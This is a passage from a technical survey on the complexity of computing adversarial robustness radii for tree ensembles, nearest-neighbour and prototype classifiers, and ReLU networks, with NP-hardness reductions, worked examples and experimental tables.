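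Boosted trees add up real-valued scores, so the tree whose output changes under the smallest perturbation may contribute too little to matter. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tree that first tests x₁ ≤ 10. Its left child tests x₂ ≤ 5 and has leaves with values 0.2 and 0.8, and its right child tests x₂ ≤ 8 and has leaves with values 0.3 and 0.6. The input (9.1, 0.1) reaches the leaf with value 0.2. Raising x₁ by 1 increases the score by only 0.1, while raising x₂ by 5 increases it by 0.6. Which change is better depends on how much the other trees can add to the score within the same distance.

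Under ℓ∞, changing one tree's output doesn't reduce the perturbation allowed for the others, so we can optimize each tree separately. We take the best leaf within distance k in every tree and add up the gains, which takes time linear in the number of nodes.

The decision problem is NP-hard under ℓ1 and ℓ2. Wang and colleagues' reduction implies this, since it uses one stump per feature and such an ensemble is large-spread for every budget. Calzavara and colleagues prove the ℓ1 case by reducing from subset-sum, which asks whether some of the positive whole numbers s₁, …, s_m add up to a target G.

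Each number sᵢ becomes a stump on its own feature that outputs sᵢ if the feature is above sᵢ and 0 otherwise. Every feature starts at 1/(m + 1), the label changes when the score reaches G, and the perturbation's ℓ1 norm can be at most G. Crossing the thresholds of a set of k numbers requires a norm slightly greater than their sum minus k/(m + 1). Since k/(m + 1) is less than 1, any set with a sum of G + 1 or more requires a norm above G. Any set with a sum below G leaves the score too low to change the label, so only sets that add up to exactly G remain.

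For example, take the numbers 3, 5 and 6 with G = 8. The features start at 0.25, so the distances to the thresholds are 2.75, 4.75 and 5.75. Crossing the first two thresholds requires a total change of 7.5 and gives a score of 8, so the label changes. Crossing the first and third would give a score of 9, but the total change of 8.5 is over the budget.

Calzavara and colleagues solve the problem in pseudo-polynomial time by filling in a knapsack table one tree at a time, choosing at most one new leaf in each tree. They first multiply the distances for ℓ1, or the squared distances for ℓ2, by a power of ten to make them whole numbers. If this makes the table too large, they round the distances down and the budget up, which may cause false alarms but never misses an attack.

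Their theorem also includes ℓ0 among the NP-hard cases, but this is wrong unless P = NP, because their own algorithm runs in polynomial time under ℓ0. Its table has one row per tree and one column for each number of changed features, so it needs at most d + 1 columns. The subset-sum proof doesn't carry over to ℓ0 because crossing any stump's threshold adds exactly 1 to the distance, so the distances can't encode the numbers.

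| Ensemble | ℓ0 | ℓ1 and ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of stumps | polynomial | weakly NP-hard | polynomial |
| Large-spread, equal votes | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Large-spread, boosted | polynomial | weakly NP-hard | linear |
| Unrestricted, depth 2 or more | NP-hard even with small numbers | NP-hard even with small numbers | NP-hard even with small numbers |

The entries for large-spread ensembles apply to the decision problem at budgets for which the ensemble is large-spread.

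### Training large-spread ensembles

Ordinary training doesn't produce large-spread ensembles. One could train many trees and keep a subset of a given size in which no two trees have thresholds too close together, but Calzavara and colleagues prove that finding such a subset is NP-hard. In their experiments, no two trees from an ordinary random forest could be kept together, because the trees tended to reuse the same important features, often with the same thresholds.

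Their algorithm therefore moves thresholds as well as selecting trees. It trains several times as many trees as needed and starts with a random one. At each step it considers the tree that conflicts with the current ensemble on the fewest features. It pushes each conflicting pair of thresholds apart by a random amount. This may create new conflicts, so it repeats the step until none remain or it reaches a limit. If conflicts remain, it discards the tree. To make room for more trees, it can also divide the features into groups and train a separate set of trees on each group.

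They compared forests of 101 trees with a maximum depth of 6 on four two-class datasets. The table gives the results for the largest budget on each dataset. Robustness is the share of test inputs that the forest classifies correctly under every ℓ∞ change within the budget. It is given as a range where the solver ran out of time on some inputs.

| Dataset | Budget k | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, large-spread |
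|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.015 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62–0.72 | 0.94 |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirt or dress | 0.015 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.89 |
| REWEMA (malware) | 0.015 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Webspam | 0.0006 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The large-spread condition did not reduce accuracy on MNIST, but it lowered accuracy by 9 or 10 percentage points on the two security datasets. On Webspam, robustness rose by only one point. Calzavara and colleagues found that the ordinary malware forest relied heavily on a few numerical features, while the large-spread one made more use of categorical features, which are harder to alter by small amounts. With 25 trees of depth 4, accuracy fell by at most 2 points on any dataset, but forests of that size were mostly less accurate even without the condition.

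Boosting reduces the loss of accuracy. Calzavara and colleagues modified LightGBM, a widely used boosting library, so that each new tree avoids thresholds within 2k of those in earlier trees. Later trees can still correct the mistakes of earlier ones. On Webspam with a budget of 0.0006, the boosted model's accuracy was 0.97, compared with 0.85 for the voting forest. Across Webspam and the two image datasets, the boosted large-spread models lost no accuracy relative to ordinary boosted trees under ℓ∞, and at most 3 points under ℓ0 and ℓ1. They were not always more robust than ordinary boosted trees. On Fashion-MNIST with an ℓ1 budget of 0.15, their robustness was 0.66 rather than 0.72, which Calzavara and colleagues attribute to the large-spread model being much smaller.

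These ℓ∞ budgets are small, and larger ones would restrict the trees much more. If a feature ranges from 0 to 1, at most 34 trees can test it with a budget of 0.015. At 0.3, the budget that Andriushchenko and Hein used for MNIST stumps, only two trees could test the same pixel.

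## Nearest neighbours with larger k or other distances

The quadratic programs for Euclidean 1-nearest-neighbour classifiers no longer suffice when a larger k means that groups of training points determine the label, or when a different distance curves the boundary between two training points. Barceló and colleagues show that either change can make the radius NP-hard to compute.

### Several neighbours under Euclidean distance

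Suppose there are two classes and x has the negative label. With k neighbours, a class needs m = (k+1)/2 votes to win. A perturbed input z gets the positive label exactly when we can choose

- a set A of m positive training points and
- a set B of at most m − 1 negative training points

such that z is at least as close to every point of A as to every negative point outside B. The points in B are negative neighbours that the positive class can outvote.

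For example, suppose k = 3, so m = 2, and the training points on the number line are negative at −1, 1 and 3 and positive at 4 and 8. The input is x = 0. A has to contain both positive points, and B can contain one negative point. If B contains 3, z must be at least as close to 8 as to 1, so z ≥ 4.5. If B contains −1 or 1 instead, z must be at least as close to 8 as to 3, so z ≥ 5.5. The radius is therefore 4.5. With k = 1 it would be 3.5, the midpoint between 3 and 4.

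Under Euclidean distance, each comparison between two training points is a linear inequality in z. Each choice of A and B therefore gives a convex region, and a quadratic program finds the point in that region nearest to the input. There are at most n^k choices, and each program has at most mn inequalities, so the running time is n^O(k). This is polynomial for every fixed k, but it grows quickly with k. With 30,000 training points in each class, k = 1 requires 30,000 programs, k = 3 requires about 1.4 × 10¹³ and k = 5 requires about 2 × 10²¹.

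If x has the positive label, the comparisons become strict, because ties go to the positive class. Solvers need non-strict inequalities, and relaxing the strict ones is safe unless the strict region is empty. For example, if k = 1 and a positive and a negative training point coincide, the negative point never determines the label, yet its relaxed region is a whole Voronoi cell. Barceló and colleagues therefore first discard empty regions with a linear program that replaces each "> 0" with "≥ t" and checks whether t can be positive.

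If k = 1 and there are more than two labels, we can merge all the labels other than that of x. This fails for larger k. If five neighbours have the labels a, a, b, c and d, the classifier outputs a, even though three of the five have other labels. The algorithm still runs in polynomial time if both k and the number of labels are fixed. Barceló and colleagues leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists when the number of labels is not fixed.

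### Bounds for larger k

Wang and colleagues extend the bisector bound to avoid searching over groups of points. For each other-class point v, they take the m-th largest bisector distance instead of the largest, because v can join a winning majority while up to m − 1 own-class points remain closer. A majority needs m other-class points, so the m-th smallest of the resulting values is a lower bound on r*.

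In the example, the bisectors of the point at 4 are at distances 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, and those of the point at 8 are at 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5. The second-largest distances for each point are 2.5 and 4.5 respectively, and the larger of these, 4.5, equals the radius here.

For an upper bound, the method picks m nearby points of another class and solves one program that brings x closer to those points than to any point of its own class. It then drops the constraints for m − 1 own-class points that affected the solution and solves the program again. The table gives the average bounds for 100 images of the digits 0 and 8.

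| k | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.268 | 2.494 |
| 3 | 2.230 | 3.089 |
| 5 | 2.201 | 3.417 |
| 7 | 2.193 | 3.636 |
| 9 | 2.183 | 3.786 |

The average upper bound on the radius exceeds the average lower bound by 10% at k = 1 and by 73% at k = 9. We can't tell from the averages which bound is further from the true radius, so it is unclear whether using more neighbours made the classifier more robust.

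### Cliques as regular simplices

Barceló and colleagues prove that an algorithm is very unlikely to avoid an exponent that grows with k, as it does in n^O(k). They reduce from the problem of deciding whether a graph in which every node has the same number of edges contains a clique of m nodes. The classifier uses k = 2m − 1 neighbours, so a class needs m votes to win.

Each node of the graph becomes a positive training point. These points are all the same distance from the origin. The points of two adjacent nodes are also that distance apart, while those of two non-adjacent nodes are slightly further apart. The input x is the origin, where the training set has m copies of a negative point. To flip the label, x must therefore move until it is at least as close to m node points as to the origin.

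If the m nodes form a clique, their points and the origin are all equally far apart, so they are the corners of a regular simplex, such as an equilateral triangle for m = 2 or a regular tetrahedron for m = 3. The shortest perturbation that works moves x to the centre of the simplex. If two of the nodes are not adjacent, their points are further apart, so x has to move further to get close enough to both.

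Two graphs with six nodes and three edges per node show the difference. The prism consists of two triangles joined by three edges. The other graph has two groups of three nodes, with each node joined to all three nodes in the other group, so it contains no triangle. Let m = 3 and k = 5. For both graphs, the squared distance from the origin to each node's point is 12. The squared distance between two nodes' points is 12 if the nodes are adjacent and 16 if they are not.

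| Three nodes chosen | Squared distance x must move | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| all adjacent (prism only) | 4.5 | 2.12 |
| one pair not adjacent | 4.8 | 2.19 |
| no pair adjacent | 5.4 | 2.32 |

The radius is 2.12 for the prism and 2.19 for the other graph, so deciding whether r* is at most 2.15 also decides which graph contains a triangle. For general m, if the common distance is α, a clique gives a radius of α√(m/(2(m+1))). Without a clique, the radius is larger. Barceló and colleagues calculate how much larger, so they can set the budget between the two values.

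To get the required distances, they give each node a vector of zeros and ones with one block of features per node. The vector has a 1 for each adjacent node in the node's own block, and a single 1 at the node's own position in every other block. The vectors of two adjacent nodes differ in four fewer positions than those of two non-adjacent nodes, because they share a 1 in each of the two nodes' blocks. Extra features that equal 1 in every node's vector set the distance from the origin. For the two example graphs, this takes 40 features.

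The repeated negative points simplify the construction but are not necessary. Barceló and colleagues replace all but one of them with distinct points that are very close to the origin and exactly as far from every node point as the origin is.

The decision problem is therefore NP-complete when k is part of the input, and W[1]-hard when parameterized by k. The number of neighbours affects the problem's hardness in much the same way as the number of trees in an ensemble.

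### ℓ1 distance and the knapsack problem

If we measure both the distance to the neighbours and the perturbation in ℓ1, the radius is NP-hard to compute, even for k = 1 and one training point per class. With Euclidean distance, this case gives a linear classifier, whose radius has a formula.

Under ℓ1 distance, the inputs at least as close to one training point as to another need not form a convex region. For an own-class point u = (0, 0) and an other-class point v = (2, 2), the inputs (2, −2) and (−2, 2) are both at distance 4 from each training point, so both are at least as close to v as to u. Their midpoint is u, which is not.

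To see where the knapsack problem comes from, let h be the negative training point and g the positive one. An input z gets the positive label if

Σ (|zᵢ − hᵢ| − |zᵢ − gᵢ|) ≥ 0.

Each term depends on a single feature. It is constant until zᵢ reaches hᵢ, rises as zᵢ moves from hᵢ to gᵢ, and is constant again beyond gᵢ. The sum therefore resembles a sum of stumps, but with ramps instead of steps, and the features again share one budget.

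Barceló and colleagues use a version of the knapsack problem that asks whether items worth at least half the total value fit within a weight limit W. Each item becomes a feature. They set gᵢ to the item's weight and make hᵢ smaller than gᵢ by an amount proportional to the item's value and at most ½. The input is the origin. The table shows an example with three items.

| Weight | Value | h | g | Term at 0 | Term at g |
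|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.8 | 3 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.6 | 4 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

At the origin the sum is −1.1, so the label is negative. Moving a feature from 0 to gᵢ adds the item's weight to the total weight and reverses the sign of its term. The sum becomes non-negative when the selected items have a total value of at least 5.5, half the value of all the items. The lightest such selection is the first two items, with total weight 7 and total value 6. They bring the sum to 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.1.

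This is slightly more than necessary, so the second feature can stop at 3.95, and the radius is 6.95 instead of 7. The reduction still works when the radius is slightly smaller like this. If two features stop partway up their ramps, we can lower one and raise the other by the same amount until one reaches an end of its ramp, without changing the sum or the total distance. So at most one feature needs to stop partway, which reduces the distance by less than ½. Since the weights are whole numbers, rounding r* up gives the weight of the lightest selection.

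The proof extends to any odd k by adding k − 1 training points near the origin, half from each class. An extra feature puts g and h far away, so the added points are always among the k nearest neighbours and their votes cancel. The closer of g and h then decides the class. The construction uses only (k+1)/2 training points per class.

With one training point per class, the problem is only weakly NP-hard. The argument for this does not come from a published paper. At most one feature stops partway up its ramp, and every other feature stays where it started or stops at one end. If the coordinates are small whole numbers, we can therefore try each feature as the one that stops partway and fill in a knapsack table for the rest.

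### Separate norms for the neighbours and the perturbation

Wang and colleagues can compute ℓ1 radii by linear programming despite this NP-hardness result because they use ℓ1 only to measure the radius. They choose the neighbours by Euclidean distance, which keeps the constraints linear, whereas Barceló and colleagues use ℓ1 for both.

Euclidean and ℓ1 neighbours give different radii for the same training points. In the knapsack example with Euclidean neighbours, the boundary is a hyperplane, so the formula for linear models gives an ℓ1 radius of 4.475/0.5 = 8.95. With ℓ1 neighbours, the radius is 6.95.

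Voráček and Hein analyse all nine combinations of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ for nearest-prototype classifiers. These work like 1-nearest-neighbour classifiers, except that a training algorithm can choose the labelled points, called prototypes, instead of storing the data. The results below are for features that must stay between 0 and 1.

| Distance to the prototypes | ℓ1 perturbation | ℓ2 perturbation | ℓ∞ perturbation |
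|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | NP-hard | NP-hard | polynomial |
| ℓ2 | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| ℓ∞ | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

With ℓ1 distance to the prototypes, the knapsack proof also covers ℓ2 perturbations if we replace the item weights with their square roots. Under ℓ∞ perturbations, each feature has its own budget, as with stumps. For a given other-class prototype v, we move every feature towards v by up to the budget, stopping if it reaches v's value. Each move reduces the distance to v by its full length and the distance to any own-class prototype by at most that much. The same perturbation is therefore best against all own-class prototypes, so we can compute the budget needed for each one separately and take the largest. In the knapsack example, the ℓ∞ radius is 3.95, reached at (3, 3.95, 3.95).

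When distance to the prototypes is measured in ℓ∞, computing the radius is hard because there can be many prototypes. With one prototype per class and unbounded features, it takes at most O(d log d) time under all three perturbation norms. For many prototypes, Voráček and Hein prove hardness by a reduction from 3-SAT. Each variable becomes a feature between 0 and 1, and there is one extra feature. The only prototype of the other class is (0, …, 0, 3). The extra feature can't exceed 1, so every permitted input is at distance 2 or more from this prototype.

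Each clause becomes an own-class prototype with −1 for each variable that appears without negation, 2 for each negated variable and 0 elsewhere. For the clause "p or not q or r", the prototype is (−1, 2, −1, 0). Every permitted input is within distance 2 of it, and is at distance exactly 2 only if p = 1, q = 0 or r = 1. The input can therefore tie with the other class only if it makes every clause true. Voráček and Hein count such a tie as a change of label, but replacing the 3 with 2.9 gives the same result without relying on ties.

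This proof depends on the limits on the features, because the other-class prototype lies outside the permitted range and x could otherwise move onto it. Barceló and colleagues consider features without limits and leave open the complexity for ℓp with p above 2 when the same norm measures both distances. They ask whether Euclidean distance is the only one for which the problem is tractable.

Good bounds are possible for trained models even when the exact radius is NP-hard to compute. For a classifier with ℓ∞ prototypes on MNIST, Voráček and Hein certified 78.68% of the test images as correctly classified under every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.3. Their attacks failed on 78.86%, so 0.18% of the images remained undecided. Their lower bound treats each pair of prototypes separately, like the Euclidean bisector bound.

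They also prove that the older half-the-difference bound holds for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. In the knapsack example, the bound is only (12 − 10.9)/2 = 0.55, while the radius is 6.95.

Voráček and Hein also tried LPIPS, a distance between images designed to match human perception. It is the Euclidean distance between the features that a fixed neural network computes from the two images, so the hyperplane formula gives a bound in feature space. Finding the exact radius would require knowing which feature vectors come from real images, and they describe this constraint as computationally intractable. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, their classifier was 80.3% accurate. At a perturbation size from earlier work, they certified 40.5% of the images and an attack failed on 70.3%, so the true robust accuracy could be anywhere between those two figures.

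### Yes/no features and vertex cover

When all features are 0 or 1, the natural distance is the Hamming distance, the number of features in which two inputs differ. It gives the same neighbours as Euclidean distance, so the same linear inequalities define the regions, but the perturbed input must also consist of zeros and ones. Each quadratic program therefore becomes an integer program, and integer programming is NP-hard in general.

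Barceló and colleagues prove that computing the radius is NP-hard for every odd k by reducing from vertex cover, which asks for the fewest vertices that include an endpoint of every edge. A simplified version of their construction for k = 1 has one feature per vertex and one extra feature. Each edge becomes a positive training point whose only 1s are in the features for its two endpoints and in the extra feature. The only negative training point is all zeros, and the input x is all ones.

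Suppose the graph has V vertices, and we set the extra feature and the features of a set S of vertices to 0. The distance to the negative point is then V − |S|, and the distance to an edge's point is V − |S| − 1 plus 2 for each of the edge's endpoints in S. The negative point is therefore closer exactly when S contains at least one endpoint of the edge. Leaving the extra feature at 1 doesn't help, because S would then have to contain both endpoints of every edge. The radius is therefore one more than the size of the smallest vertex cover.

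For example, take a path through the vertices A, B, C and D, with edges AB, BC and CD.

| Features set to 0 | Distance to AB | Distance to BC | Distance to CD | Distance to negative point | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | + |
| B, extra | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | + |
| B, C, extra | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | − |

B alone leaves the edge CD uncovered, and the point for CD is then closer than the negative point. B and C cover all three edges, so r* is 3.

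For larger k, Barceló and colleagues use (k+1)/2 negative points and add (k−1)/2 separate edges to the graph. The negative class can then win the vote with up to (k−1)/2 edges uncovered, which compensates for the added edges.

All the numbers in this construction are small, so the problem has no pseudo-polynomial algorithm unless P = NP. However, the construction needs many training points. With one training point per class, the problem is easy under Hamming distance. Flipping a feature matters only if the two points differ in it, and each such flip towards the other-class point changes the difference between the distances by 2, so we can count how many flips it takes to change the prediction.

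### A class that never wins the vote

For k = 1, the feasibility question is trivial if no training point appears in both classes and the features can take the values of any training point. Moving x onto a training point of the other class makes that point x's nearest neighbour, which changes the prediction. For k ≥ 3, the other nearest neighbours may outvote that point.

Suppose k = 3 and the training set has positive points at 0 and 2 on the number line and negative points at 0.9 and 1.1. An input is classified as positive only if both positive points are among its three nearest neighbours. But the positive point further from the input is always further away than both negative points, so it is never among the three nearest. The classifier therefore labels every input negative, although half the training points are positive.

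Under Euclidean distance with fixed k, checking feasibility takes polynomial time because a linear program can check each of the n^O(k) regions for a solution. Under ℓ1, a version of the same problem is NP-complete if the training set may contain repeated points. To prove this, Barceló and colleagues take whole numbers v₁, …, v_d and place one positive point at the origin, another at (2v₁, …, 2v_d) and two negative points at the midpoint (v₁, …, v_d). Some input gets the positive label exactly when the numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums.

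For instance, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 can be split into two groups with equal sums, because 1 + 2 = 3. The input (2, 4, 0) is then at ℓ1 distance 6 from all four training points, and the tie goes to the positive class. The numbers 1, 1 and 3 have no such split, so no input gets the positive label.

Under Hamming distance, feasibility is NP-complete for every odd k ≥ 3, even without repeated points. Barceló and colleagues again reduce from vertex cover. By adding vertices to the graph, we can assume that the question is whether some set of half the vertices covers every edge. For k = 3, we use one feature for each of the n vertices and two extra features. There are only two positive training points:

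- one with 0 for every vertex and (1, 0) in the extra features,
- one with 1 for every vertex and (0, 1) in the extra features.

Each edge becomes three negative points, which have a 1 at the edge's two endpoints and (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) in the extra features.

The positive class wins only if both its points are close enough to the input, and moving the input towards one moves it away from the other. An input that has 0 for half the vertices, 1 for the other half and (0, 0) in the extra features is at distance n/2 + 1 from both positive points. If the vertices set to 0 cover an edge, the edge's negative points are all at distance n/2 + 1 or more. If they leave an edge uncovered, its three negative points are all closer than that and outvote the positive class. Barceló and colleagues check that no other kind of input helps the positive class win.

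For the path through A, B, C and D, setting B and C to 0 gives the input (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0). Both positive points are at distance 3, no negative point is closer, and the label is positive. If we join all four vertices to one another instead, a cover needs three vertices, so no input gets the positive label and the radius at every input is infinite.

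## Which approximation ratios are ruled out for which models

Weng and colleagues show that the ℓ1 radius of a ReLU network is hard even to approximate. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates it within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of neurons. For a million neurons, that factor is about 13.7. The proof reduces from set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets from a given collection that together contain all m elements. Under the same assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm for set cover has a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln m, where o(1) is a term that vanishes as m grows.

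### How a network encodes set cover

Each of the d sets becomes an input feature, and x is 0 in every feature. The first neurons turn each feature into a signal that is positive only if the feature exceeds 1 − 1/d. For each element, the network takes the largest signal among the sets that contain it, and the output is the smallest of these maxima. ReLUs can compute both operations, since max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a). The output is positive exactly when the sets whose features exceed 1 − 1/d cover every element. So if the smallest cover has s sets, the ℓ1 radius is s(1 − 1/d).

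For example, if the elements are 1 to 4 and the sets are A = {1, 2}, B = {2, 3} and C = {3, 4}, then A and C together cover all four elements and no single set does. With d = 3, the features for A and C both have to pass 2/3, so the radius is 4/3.

In this proof, n is the number of elements. The network has more than n neurons because it also needs neurons for the sets and for the maxima and minima. The number of neurons is polynomial in n, so its logarithm is at most a constant factor larger than log n. The bound is therefore still logarithmic in the number of neurons, but the constant may be smaller than 0.99.

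Weng and colleagues also show that, under the exponential time hypothesis (the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time), there is a constant c > 0 such that no algorithm can reach this ratio in 2^o(n^c) time.

### Tree ensembles

For tree ensembles, Kantchelian and colleagues showed by reduction from 3-SAT that it is NP-hard to tell whether the robustness radius is finite or infinite. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore approximate the radius within any finite ratio unless P = NP.

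One could object that this argument relies on classifiers that never output the other label. The owner of a trained model usually knows at least one input with each label, and so knows that r* is finite. If an algorithm only has to work in that case, the hardness of deciding feasibility does not rule out any approximation ratio.

We can answer the objection by changing the ensemble so that its radius is always finite. This construction does not come from a published paper.

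We lower every threshold in the m clause trees from 0.5 to 0.001 and let x be 0 in every feature. If x satisfies the formula, there is nothing left to decide, so suppose it doesn't. We add a spare feature that no clause uses, and a stump that returns m² + 1 if that feature is above 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The clause trees' outputs always sum to at least −m², so raising the spare feature past 0.9 always changes the label.

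If the formula is satisfiable, moving the right variables just past 0.001 also changes the label, and the ℓ∞ radius is 0.001. If it is unsatisfiable, only the spare feature can change the label, and the radius is 0.9. An algorithm with a ratio below 900 could tell these cases apart and so solve 3-SAT.

For instance, no assignment satisfies all eight clauses that contain each of p, q and r, negated or not, so the radius is 0.9. If we drop the clause "not p or not q or not r", setting all three variables to true satisfies the other seven, and the radius falls to 0.001.

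If we shrink the thresholds to 10⁻¹⁰⁰, each takes about a hundred digits to write, and the two radii differ by a factor of 9 × 10⁹⁹. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a constant approximation ratio, or even one that grows polynomially with the size of the ensemble. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2, several variables may have to move at once. With v variables, this multiplies the smaller radius by up to v under ℓ1 and up to √v under ℓ2, so we lower the thresholds further to compensate.

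Trees of depth 2 are again enough. MAX-2-SAT asks whether at least k clauses can be true at once. In its ensemble, the total is never below 1 − 2k, so a stump that adds 2k when the spare feature passes 0.9 has the same effect.

The ratio that can be ruled out is limited if the features have limited precision. If pixels have 256 brightness levels between 0 and 1, any pixel that changes does so by at least 1/255 and at most 1. Always answering 1 for the ℓ∞ radius therefore gives a ratio of at most 255, provided that r* is finite. Putting the clause thresholds between 0 and 1/255 and the spare threshold just below 1 makes the two radii 1/255 and 1, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio below 255.

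### Counting changed features

Small thresholds don't help under ℓ0, because a changed feature can take any value. A stump on one spare feature would make the radius 1 for every formula. Instead, we add a tree that tests M spare features one after another and returns m² + 1 only if all of them are above 0.5. The ℓ0 radius is then at most v if the formula is satisfiable and M if it isn't.

With 100 variables and M = 10,000, the ensemble has 10,100 features and the radii differ by a factor of at least 100. Setting M to a higher power of v brings the factor closer to d, the total number of features, which rules out a ratio of d^(1−ε) for every ε > 0. Always answering d achieves a ratio of at most d when r* is finite, so hardly any improvement on that answer is possible. The same holds for ℓ1 when all features are 0 or 1.

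### A stronger bound for ReLU networks

Feasibility is also hard for ReLU networks, so the same method might improve on the set-cover bound. Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input satisfies one set of linear constraints while its output satisfies another. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange found and repaired gaps in the proof.

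The original proof that the problem is in NP relies on guessing an input, but it doesn't show that the input can be written with few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which linear piece of its activation function each neuron uses, which leaves a linear program to solve. They also correct the part of the reduction from 3-SAT that makes real-valued inputs behave like truth values. Their article, which expands *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), shows that the problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output, and also when the weights and biases are limited to zero, one negative value and one positive value.

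For the radius, we need a network that has no constraints on its input and predicts the label from the sign of a single score. The following one does not come from a published paper. Each variable of a 3-SAT formula becomes a feature, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Let e(xᵢ) be the distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1, which takes four ReLUs to compute. For each clause C, let L_C be the sum of its three conditions, where a plain variable contributes xᵢ and a negated one contributes 1 − xᵢ. The score is

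F(x) = ½ − Σ e(xᵢ) − Σ max(0, 1 − L_C).

A satisfying assignment has no penalties and scores ½. Suppose the formula is unsatisfiable. Take any input, round every feature to the nearer of 0 and 1, and let E be the total distance moved. The rounded input makes some clause C false, so L_C is 0 after rounding and was at most E before. The penalties at the original input therefore total at least E + max(0, 1 − E), which is at least 1, so the score is at most −½.

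For the single clause "p or q or not r", the input (0, 0, 1) scores −½. Moving p to 0.4 reduces the clause penalty from 1 to 0.6 but adds a penalty of 0.4 for being away from 0, so the score stays at −½. At p = 1, the score is ½.

The rest of the argument is the same as for trees. We multiply each input by 1/θ, so that a variable becomes true at θ instead of 1. We then add a spare feature s and the term 10m · max(0, s − 0.9), where m is the number of clauses. Raising s to 1 adds m to the score, which makes it positive when the other features are 0. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the radius at x = 0 is between 0.9 and 1 under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. If it is satisfiable, the radius is at most θ under ℓ∞ and vθ under ℓ1.

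With 100 variables and θ = 10⁻⁶, the ℓ1 radius is either at most 0.0001 or at least 0.9, a factor of 9,000. Smaller values of θ rule out every polynomial ratio, so the ℓ1 radius is much harder to approximate than the logarithmic bound implies. These networks have a single hidden layer but large weights. A deeper network can replace a weight of a million with twenty extra layers that each double the signal.

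To get the ℓ0 result for features between 0 and 1, we introduce M spare features s₁, …, s_M and add m · max(0, s₁ + … + s_M − M + 1) to the original score. This term is zero unless all M spare features change.

For the exact radius, *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) proves that attacking ReLU networks is NP-hard under ℓ∞ and under ℓp for finite p. Attacking polynomial-time classifiers in general is therefore NP-hard, since they include ReLU networks. Some of these classifiers, such as linear models, are not computationally hard to attack.

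### Where the set-cover argument is still needed

In the network that encodes set cover, raising a feature never lowers the score, so the set-cover bound holds even for monotone classifiers. We can decide feasibility for such a classifier just by setting every feature to its highest value and checking the label. Neither of the 3-SAT constructions is monotone, so they don't cover this case.

The same bound holds for monotone tree ensembles, by an argument that is also not from a published paper. Each of the n elements becomes a tree that tests the features of the sets containing it. The tree returns +1 if any of these features is above 0.5 and −n otherwise. Starting from all zeros, the total becomes positive exactly when the chosen sets cover every element, so the ℓ0 radius is the size of the smallest cover. Here n is the number of trees, so the constant in the bound of 0.99 ln n does not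 change.

There is also an inapproximability result for polynomial threshold functions, though it concerns learning a robust classifier rather than computing a radius. A polynomial threshold function predicts a label from the sign of a polynomial, and is a linear classifier if the polynomial has degree 1. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (2019) shows that one can learn a robust degree-1 classifier efficiently without giving up any robustness, but that at degree 2, keeping the loss of robustness to a factor γ = o(√η) is NP-hard. Here η is the factor within which it is hard to approximate quadratic programming, a combinatorial problem.

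### One neighbour under Hamming distance

In a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, any training point of the other class shows that r* is finite. We therefore can't rule out approximation ratios by showing that it is hard to decide whether r* is finite, but we can rule some out by a reduction from set cover. Barceló and colleagues prove that computing the exact radius under Hamming distance is NP-hard by a reduction from vertex cover. We can extend their construction to sets of any size, but this extension is unpublished.

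Let x be all ones, and let the only other-class point be all zeros. We describe each own-class point by the set b of features in which it is 1. If we set the features in T to 0, the distances are

- d − |T| to the other-class point,
- d − |T| − |b| + 2|T ∩ b| to the own-class point b.

The other-class point is closer exactly when T contains more than half the ones of b. The label therefore changes when this is true for every b.

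In the vertex-cover reduction, each b consists of the two endpoints of an edge and one extra feature. Vertex cover can't give a logarithmic bound, because a simple algorithm approximates it within a factor of 2. The algorithm repeatedly takes both endpoints of an uncovered edge, at least one of which must be in any cover. We therefore use hitting set, which asks for the fewest elements that include a member of every given set. This is set cover with the roles of sets and elements exchanged, so the logarithmic bound applies, where n is now the number of sets to hit.

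For a set of size s, we give b ones at the set's s elements and at s − 1 dummy features, which all the sets share. If T contains the dummies and at least one element of the set, it contains at least s of the 2s − 1 ones, which is more than half. If T contains none of the set's elements, it contains at most s − 1 of the ones, which is less than half.

For example, the sets {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4} and {2, 4, 5} need two dummies, D and E. One of the smallest hitting sets is {3, 4}, so we set 3, 4, D and E to 0.

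| Training point | Ones | Ones set to 0 | Distance from perturbed input |
|---|---|---|---|
| own class | 1, 2, 3, D, E | 3 of 5 | 4 |
| own class | 3, 4, D | 3 of 3 | 6 |
| own class | 2, 4, 5, D, E | 3 of 5 | 4 |
| other class | none | – | 3 |

No set of three features works, so the radius is 4.

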